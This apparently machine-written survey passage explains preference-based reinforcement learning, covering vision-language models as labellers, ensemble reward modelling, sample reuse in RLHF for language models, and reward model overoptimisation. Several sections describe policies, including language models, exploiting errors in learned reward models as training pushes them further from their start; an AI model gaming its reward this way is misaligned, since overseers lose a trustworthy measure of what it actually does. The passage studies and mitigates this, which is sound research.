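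Their reward model first turns each state and action into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, called a latent space. A second network then turns a sample from that distribution into a reward. The training loss is

loss = preference loss + φ × distance from a standard normal distribution

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The second term pulls every state and action towards the same distribution, so the model has to justify any difference in reward with evidence from the labels. Xue and colleagues set φ to 100, a surprisingly strong constraint. On the running cheetah, raising φ from 1 to 10 to 100 improved the score from about 200 to 400 to nearly 600.

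The method also gives more weight to the more confident models in an ensemble. A model that has learned little about an input leaves its distribution close to the standard one, so a larger distance from the standard distribution means more confidence. If two models have distances of 1 and 2, their weights are 27% and 73%. In a test on two-legged walking, this weighting made training more stable than a plain average did.

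Xue's group tested the new method with 100 simulated teachers, each with its own randomly chosen β, γ, mistake rate and threshold for ties. On two-legged walking, PEBBLE scored about half what it did with a perfect teacher, while the new method almost matched the perfect-teacher result. Cheng and colleagues point out that Xue's group used roughly 100 times as many labels as they did in their own experiments.

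The simulated teachers differed in accuracy, but all judged by the same true reward. Real people may want different things. If half preferred a fast walk and half a slow one, a single reward model could not satisfy both groups, however stable its predictions were.

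## Can a vision-language model supply the labels?

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can replace the person who compares clips. Someone writes a short description of the task, and for each query the program sends the model this description with two images or clips and asks which is closer to the goal. The program then uses the answer as it would a person's label, and the rest of the off-policy loop stays the same.

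### The model in the teacher's place

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model as the teacher in PEBBLE. Its program still relabels the whole replay buffer after each refit of the reward model. The other main change is that each clip is a single image, so the Bradley-Terry formula compares two rewards instead of two sums of rewards.

Each query takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model describes both images and how they differ with respect to the goal. In the second, it turns that description into a label: 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 if the comparison is uncertain or shows no difference. The program discards pairs labelled −1. Using a single call lowered the success rate on three of four tasks.

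Google's Gemini Pro labelled six of the seven simulated tasks. It did poorly on folding a cloth, so OpenAI's GPT-4V labelled that one. On every task except cloth folding, agents trained on these labels did at least as well as agents trained on labels from the true reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the true reward is also higher when the robot grasps the cube, which the task doesn't require.

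Asking the model for comparisons worked better than asking it to score each image from 0 to 1. In the drawer task, most of the scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. But *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports good results from ratings, so comparisons may not always be the better choice.

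Wang and colleagues also made the images easier to judge. In the robot-arm tasks, they made the robot transparent, centred the camera on the object and started the gripper close to it. With a physical robot, someone would have to edit the arm out of each image.

Single images can't show movement. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. If each position must score higher than the one before, then after a full lap the first position would have to score higher than itself. Agents trained on a reward for single positions failed, but they succeeded when a network compared the current image with an earlier one and rewarded progress between them.

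### How often the labels are wrong

Models label pairs more accurately when the two images clearly differ. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SPEAR* with five open models, using pairs of frames from successful demonstrations of four robot-arm tasks. They told the models to be cautious. The table shows averages in percent, though some tasks had no results for the widest gaps.

| Frames apart | No preference given | Correct when a preference was given |
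|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9 | 61.5 |
| 6–10 | 70.5 | 84.9 |
| 11–20 | 67.4 | 97.1 |
| 21–30 | 48.3 | 99.2 |
| 31 or more | 28.3 | 99.7 |

In a successful demonstration, the later frame is usually closer to the goal, but clips from a learning agent are harder to compare because neither may show any progress. In Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Gemini compared clips from a fixed dataset in which about half the attempts had succeeded, using the first, middle and last frame of each clip. About 70% of its labels were correct on three tasks and 81% on a fourth, and it labelled between 3% and 36% of pairs as equal.

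These errors lowered performance, but not drastically. Luu and colleagues trained policies directly on the labels with contrastive preference learning. The average success rate was 70% with Gemini's labels, 78% with labels from the true reward, and 52% with plain imitation of the dataset. The largest drop was on sweeping, from 84% with the true reward's labels to 66% with Gemini's.

Performance was slightly better without the pairs that Gemini called equal, whereas ties from simulated teachers often helped. Gemini may have called pairs equal only because three small frames didn't show enough to choose between them.

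Accuracy also depends heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues tested ten models with 100 pairs per task, balanced so that guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 70% and 91% across ten tasks, while Gemma 3, a smaller open model, never scored above 54%. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, was right on only 7% of the drawer pairs. Reversing its answers would have made 93% correct, so its mistakes there were systematic. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

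The models in Wu's experiments also tended to favour an image because of its position in the prompt, often the later one, and sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. Wu's group largely removed both problems by having the model describe each image separately before comparing them.

### Sending only the uncertain pairs to a better teacher

An embedding model is a much faster labeller. It turns an image and a sentence into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a method called ROVED. To compare two clips, ROVED adds up the similarity between the task description and every image in each clip, then labels the clip with the higher total as better. This takes less than 0.009 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a large vision-language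 model.

Agents trained on these similarities alone had little success, so ROVED checks the labels with RIME's filter. RIME drops labels that look doubtful but not clearly wrong, whereas ROVED sends some of those pairs to a better teacher, called the oracle. After an initial 250 oracle labels, ROVED labels 128 new pairs every 3,000 steps and sends at most 32 of them to the oracle.

The oracle's answers train the reward model and two small networks that adjust the embedding model to the task. The adjusted model also learns to predict which action led from one image to the next, which requires no labels. Without this extra training, success rates rose at first but fell once the policy moved beyond the behaviour the oracle had judged.

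ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels on most of eight robot-arm tasks, and with 80% fewer on opening a drawer. When its embedding model had already been adjusted for opening a door, ROVED needed 2,500 oracle labels for the drawer, while PEBBLE needed 25,000. The paper reports this as a 90% reduction, which seems to leave out the labels used for the door.

Ghosh and colleagues say that the oracle can be a person or a vision-language model, but they don't clearly say what it was in their main experiments. It was almost certainly a simulated teacher, because they ran PEBBLE with up to 30,000 labels per task and repeated each experiment five times. In a separate test on a few tasks, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle. In that test, ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 queries as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000, which saves about 14 hours at 5 seconds per query.

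The filter never sends a pair to the oracle if the embedding model and the reward model make the same mistake on it. Such shared mistakes are likely, because the reward model is trained partly on the embedding model's labels.

### Asking questions that the model can answer

SPEAR, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, tries to avoid queries that the model won't answer. A small network learns from earlier responses to predict whether the model will express a preference. The program then scores each candidate pair:

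score = probability of an answer × information gain

Suppose one pair would provide 0.35 bits of information but has a 20% chance of getting an answer, while another would provide 0.20 bits and has an 80% chance. Multiplying the two numbers gives scores of 0.07 and 0.16, so the program ranks the second pair higher. It also avoids choosing many similar pairs for the same session.

SPEAR also has the vision-language model write a rough reward formula before training, because an untrained robot does little worth comparing. The formula uses quantities that a real robot could measure, such as the distance between the gripper and an object. The agent trains on this formula while the program collects labels, and switches to the learned reward when its score under the formula stops improving. After the switch, it sometimes acts at random for a while to keep its experience varied.

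Wu's group compared methods on six robot-arm tasks with five runs each. The open model InternVL3-78B labelled the pairs for both SPEAR and RL-VLM-F. SPEAR's final success rate averaged 89%, versus 65% for RL-VLM-F and 63% for agents trained only on a reward formula written by a model. PEBBLE reached 51% even though its simulated teacher made no mistakes, so SPEAR's lead can't come from more accurate labels alone.

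Tests on the drawer task suggest that exploration matters a great deal. The success rate was 25% with neither the starting formula nor the random periods, 67% with only the formula, 74% with only the random periods and 88% with both. Success also depended on how the program chose queries. The rate was 14% when it chose them at random, 21% when it used information gain alone, 70% when it used the chance of an answer alone and 81% when it used the combined score. A simulated teacher supplied the labels in these tests, abstaining and erring at rates based on the five open models.

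With real model labels and no starting formula, RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 queries to reach 30% success on the drawer task, and 55.5% of them produced no preference. SPEAR needed 960 queries, and 29.6% of them produced none. The two methods used similar numbers of usable labels, 729 and 676, so SPEAR needed fewer queries mainly because a larger share of its queries produced a preference.

Using a vision-language model saves human attention, but it isn't necessarily faster. Each query took about 30 seconds, and the total time fell from 13.6 hours to 9.1. At four seconds per label, a person could have answered all 1,640 queries in under two hours.

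Wu and colleagues also trained a physical arm from scratch, using a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the teacher. Learning to open a drawer took 18,200 steps and 720 comparisons. Someone had to reset the drawer after every 50 steps, or about 364 times. A person would have taken about 48 minutes to answer the 720 queries, so labelling would probably have been a small part of the human work. The paper reports when the policies converged but gives no success rates for the physical arm.

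### Ranking several images at once

A vision-language model can also rank several images in one call. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images from best to worst. They trained the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices. For three images with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the probability of ranking them in that order is

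P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)) × exp(r₂) / (exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 0.67 × 0.73 = 49%, compared with 17% if every order were equally likely. Another option is to split a ranking into pairs and use the usual loss. A ranking of five images contains ten pairs.

The table shows success rates in percent after 100,000 steps, averaged over five runs. Each method labelled four pairs or groups per round. The last row shows what the paper calls the oracle, a reference agent probably trained on the benchmark's own reward.

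| Feedback | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Pairs, two calls each (RL-VLM-F) | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Whole rankings of 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Whole rankings of 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Whole rankings of 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
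| Reference agent | 86 | 100 | 88 |

No format is clearly better. The standard errors reach 22 percentage points, and no difference between whole and split rankings is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The choice of images seems to matter more. With only one ranking of three images per round, success on the drawer task averaged 27% with random images and 93% with images from different stages of the task, although this comparison used only three runs.

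The ranking prompt required a complete order even when the differences were subtle, so the model couldn't abstain on close pairs, where models make most of their mistakes. The results were also sensitive to the camera's position, and finding tasks that worked took several attempts. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model used to train Wu's physical arm, produced no successful policies in preliminary tests here, so a model's usefulness for training evidently depends on the rest of the system.

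### Inventing better behaviour in text

A language model can also label clips without images. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) convert each ten-step clip into a list of coordinates for the gripper, the object and the target. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then chooses the better clip.

Labels obtained this way agreed with the true reward only 58% of the time on the button-pressing task, and the agent learned little. Tu and colleagues made two changes. The program asks the model about each pair again with the two clips swapped and discards the pair if the answers conflict, which happened with 34% to 38% of pairs. It also asks the model to write a better trajectory that starts from the same state as the preferred clip. The program checks this trajectory's length and format, then adds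 a label that ranks it above the real clip.

The invented movements don't have to be physically possible, because they train only the reward model. They never enter the replay buffer, so the critic still learns from what the robot actually did. On average, the invented movements had a higher benchmark reward than the real clips the model had preferred.

The order check raised agreement on the button task to 65%. Adding the invented trajectories raised it to 72%, probably because the agent improved and produced clips that were easier to judge. Over eight robot-arm tasks, with 2,000 queries each, the method performed about as well as PEBBLE with a simulated teacher. Without the invented trajectories, success rates were poor. GPT-4o, a larger model, gave more accurate labels but cost about 20 times as much. The method also needs exact object positions, which a simulator provides but a physical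 robot would have to estimate.

### Whose judgement the reward reflects

The best argument for machine labels is that a vision-language model can keep judging new behaviour throughout training, as long as someone pays for the computing. Human labels often run out early, and the Atari experiments showed how an agent can exploit a reward model that no longer receives corrections.

When a vision-language model supplies the labels, the reward depends on how the model interprets a short instruction. "Open the drawer" doesn't specify whether the robot may yank the handle, and a single image of an open drawer wouldn't show whether it had. A person watching the clip might object to the yanking without having been told to look for it. Making the robot transparent in the images also hides how it moves.

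More detailed instructions can help, but they bring back some of the work of designing a reward. For the button task, Katkuri and colleagues gave the model instructions that were close to a reward formula. They told it to judge by the visible length of the button's shaft, and to consider the robot's fingertips only when the lengths looked equal.

Wang's, Luu's and Tu's groups measured accuracy as agreement with a benchmark's reward, and Wu's group used the order of frames in a demonstration, so the accuracy figures don't show whether a model judges as a person would. A model that consistently misreads an instruction can be harder to correct than a careless person, because repeating the question may produce the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy may inherit the model's biases, and suggest examining its behaviour before using it where safety matters.

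If a reliable signal of success is available, the labels can guide learning without defining the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gives the agent a reward of 1 for completing the task and uses the labels only for potential shaping. The potential Φ is the preference model's estimate of how promising each state is, on a scale from 0 to 0.9. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent moves from a state rated 0.3 to one rated 0.5. Shaping adds 0.195 to its reward, but moving back subtracts 0.203, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Because shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, wrong labels can only slow learning, and a small, inexpensive model can supply them. For the same reason, the labels can't make the agent prefer one successful way of doing the task over another when the two are equally good under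 the task reward.

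## Does reuse of old samples work for language models trained on preferences?

Language models can learn from answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote, and this shortens training considerably. When the reward comes from human preferences, though, most of the evidence covers answers only a few updates old, and large replay buffers like PEBBLE's are rare.

### From clips to answers

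A prompt *x* is the starting state, and the language model's answer *y* is the behaviour. The answer is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. People compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model *r*(*x*, *y*), fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, scores each answer as a whole.

The policy starts from a model π₀ that has usually learned to imitate example answers. Training maximises the average of

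r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from π₀, which discourages answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The average penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. If β is 0.05 and the policy makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as π₀ does, the penalty is 0.05 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.35, which lowers a score of 2 to 1.65.

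For language models, reusing old samples mainly saves the computing needed to generate new answers. A robot's replay buffer records how the environment responded to each action, but when a language model adds a token, the next state is just the text so far plus that token. Outside of tool use and conversation, there is no environment response to learn from. One score also covers the whole answer, so training can use it without Bellman targets, and few systems learn a Q-function from a large buffer. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), current replay methods still use policy gradients and correct for the age of each sample.

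### Why training stays close to on-policy

A policy-gradient algorithm needs the average result over answers that the current policy would write. If an older version wrote them, the program can weight each token by an importance ratio:

ρ = π_now(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 has a ratio of 1.5. The ratios of all the tokens in an answer are multiplied together, so if each of 200 tokens has become 2% more likely, the whole answer has become about 52 times as likely. A few such answers can dominate an update.

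PPO therefore uses the ratio of each token separately and limits it. The contribution of a token is

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A is the advantage, or how much better than expected the result was. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, a ratio of 1.1 contributes 1.1, so training can still make the token more likely. A ratio of 1.3 contributes 1.2, and a small change in the policy leaves that number the same, so the token has no effect on training. As the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answers, more tokens reach the limit. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, note that PPO often makes only several updates before it needs new answers.

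Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular variant of PPO, samples several answers to each prompt and uses the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average as the advantage. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind PPO's token-by-token correction assumes a separate advantage for each token, while GRPO computes one advantage for the whole answer. They therefore used GRPO only with fresh answers.

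### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids importance ratios. Under the penalised objective, the best policy gives each answer the probability

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the other and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the loss is

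loss = −log σ(β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) ≈ 0.139, which raises the predicted chance that the person picks the preferred answer from 50% to 53.5%.

The DPO loss can use preference pairs from any model, however old. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. In online DPO, the current policy writes new answers and usually a reward model ranks them, although the original method removed the need for a separate reward model.

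### Answers that are a few updates old

In practice, samples become stale because generation and training run at the same time on different machines. The two jobs need different software. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, found that a specialised program wrote answers 12 times as fast as a common training library. If the two groups of machines take turns, one is always idle. If they work in parallel, the training machines learn from answers by an earlier version of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates two sources of staleness. The model can change while an answer is still being written, and a finished answer can wait before training uses it.

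Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how old a policy's answers could be before training on them worked less well. They trained a model with 410 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the simulated teacher. In each cycle, the policy generated N batches of answers and was then updated once on each batch. The last batch was therefore N − 1 updates old when it was used, so every answer was fresh when N = 1, and the last batch was 63 updates old when N = 64.

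PPO did best with fresh answers and almost as well at N = 2, but its win rate against human-written summaries fell as N grew. RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, also deteriorated. Online DPO tolerated old answers best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. Imitating the better of two answers tolerated them less well, so Online DPO's advantage probably comes from contrasting a good answer with a bad one. Larger policies tolerated more delay, but the size of the reward model made no difference.

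They then ran generation and training in parallel, so the model trained on answers generated one update earlier. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this matched the performance of ordinary training and was 25% faster. Part of the speedup came from faster generation software that the ordinary version did not use. A test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was fairer because both versions used the faster software. Parallel training took 38% less time, and both models won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

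Training more than once on the same answers also gave the two smaller models a higher win rate for a given number of answers. But the policy moved further from its starting point to reach the same win rate.

These experiments kept the reward model fixed, so the rewards stayed current even when the answers were out of date. They therefore don't test the problem of outdated rewards, which PEBBLE solves by relabelling.

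### Old pairs against new pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model that writes the answers received the latest weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary user requests and used a learned reward model to rank the answers. The table shows scores on two instruction-following tests judged by language models.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
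|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new weights every update | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO performed clearly worse than any version trained on newer answers. A delay of up to ten updates reduced performance only slightly when evaluated with GPT-4, but more on Arena-Hard when evaluated with GPT-4o. The reward model also favoured long answers, and answers generally grew longer during online training, so the researchers accounted for length when they chose which version of each model to test.

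With a learned reward, updating the weights every 100 steps was too unstable to use. On maths problems with automatically checked answers, the same interval worked as well as fully online training. The two experiments also used different settings, so the learned reward may not have caused the instability.

Offline DPO is not always worse than an online method. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to write summaries. Offline DPO won 65% of comparisons with reference summaries and PPO won 47%, but each method was run only once. With a smaller model, the offline methods did better than the online ones when there were few labels, but worse when there were more.

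*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* uses something closer to a conventional replay buffer. Several machines fill the buffer in parallel, and training favours recent and high-reward answers. The training objective is designed for off-policy data. In tests on maths, preference tuning and automated searches for harmful answers, the method was at least four times as fast as strong baselines, including online DPO.

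### Reuse when answers can be checked

Replay has advanced further in maths and programming, where a program can check each answer. A correct solution stays correct, so its stored reward never goes out of date. But the policy still changes quickly, and Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* that simply reusing old answers can destabilise training. Their buffer discards answers above an age limit. Each batch keeps all its fresh answers and adds old ones with especially large advantages, positive or negative. This method outperformed both GRPO and simpler replay across five maths benchmarks.

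Other methods tolerate much older samples. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, reduce the learning rate when a few importance ratios dominate an update, and report stable training on answers up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports matching or exceeding GRPO on competition maths and programming with fewer samples. It does not learn a value function from old data, which it leaves to future work.

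These results show that old answers can be useful for training a language model, but the policy may exploit errors in a learned reward.

### How far a fixed reward model can be trusted

The frozen reward models in the Atari study eventually misled new agents, and the same thing happens with language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model as the simulated teacher. Smaller models learned from its labels and then supplied the reward. As training continued, the teacher's score for the policy's answers rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the score followed

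R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Here α and β are constants fitted to the curve, and β is unrelated to the penalty above. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.4. The score peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20, and by 148 the whole gain has disappeared.

Larger reward models and more labels produced better scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. A stronger KL penalty acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the true score at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, so overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model.

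The distance a policy can safely move depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

gain ≤ s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, s is the spread of true rewards and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a prompt. If p is 0.01, doubling the labels from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the limit they set by only 4%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter simulated teacher, the gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the formula predicts. This fitted better than growth in proportion to M or its square root.

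The proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which answers to compare. It therefore doesn't cover labels collected in rounds, where earlier labels improve the policy that generates the next answers.

### New labels for new answers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their models roughly every week. Their reward models were least reliable for high-scoring answers, because the training data contained few of them. So they had people compare answers from the best current policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make answers less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

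They also tested whether adding comparisons from improved models helped for reasons other than having more labels. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models, and another using the same number, with only a third from early models and the rest from improved ones. People clearly preferred the second policy. However, good answers were harder to compare. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the early pairs but 67% of the newest.

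Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the process for four rounds with a small language model and a simulated teacher. Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, as in PEBBLE. The most reliable version, unlike PEBBLE, restarted from the initial policy each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after exploiting the reward model. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

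The updates can also be much more frequent. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and they collected a label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 reward estimates disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training with 200,000. The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

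Online training needs fewer labels because it uses fresh answers, which also avoids query-policy misalignment. Earlier versions eventually collapsed, but adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this. Versions without a reward model were not competitive. Another model supplied the preference labels immediately. With human labelers, training would have to wait for each batch of labels or tolerate some delay in feedback.

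### Refitting the reward model without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels instead. They refit the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Before any adjustment, the weight of a pair is

[π(y⁺|x)·π(y⁻|x)] / [π₀(y⁺|x)·π₀(y⁻|x)]

If the policy has tripled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Like relabelling, this weighting changes the reward during training, but the policy learns from new answers and only the labels are old.

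In summarisation tests with a 1-billion-parameter model and labels from a simulated teacher, refitting twice raised the average win rate over three runs from 63% to 74%. The reweighting itself may explain only part of the gain. The raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which means a pair that has become a billion times less likely keeps about 98% of its weight.

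The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy at each refit instead of from the initial model. In a separate test with one run per version, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one refit brought it to 68.6%, and a second brought it to 71.7%.
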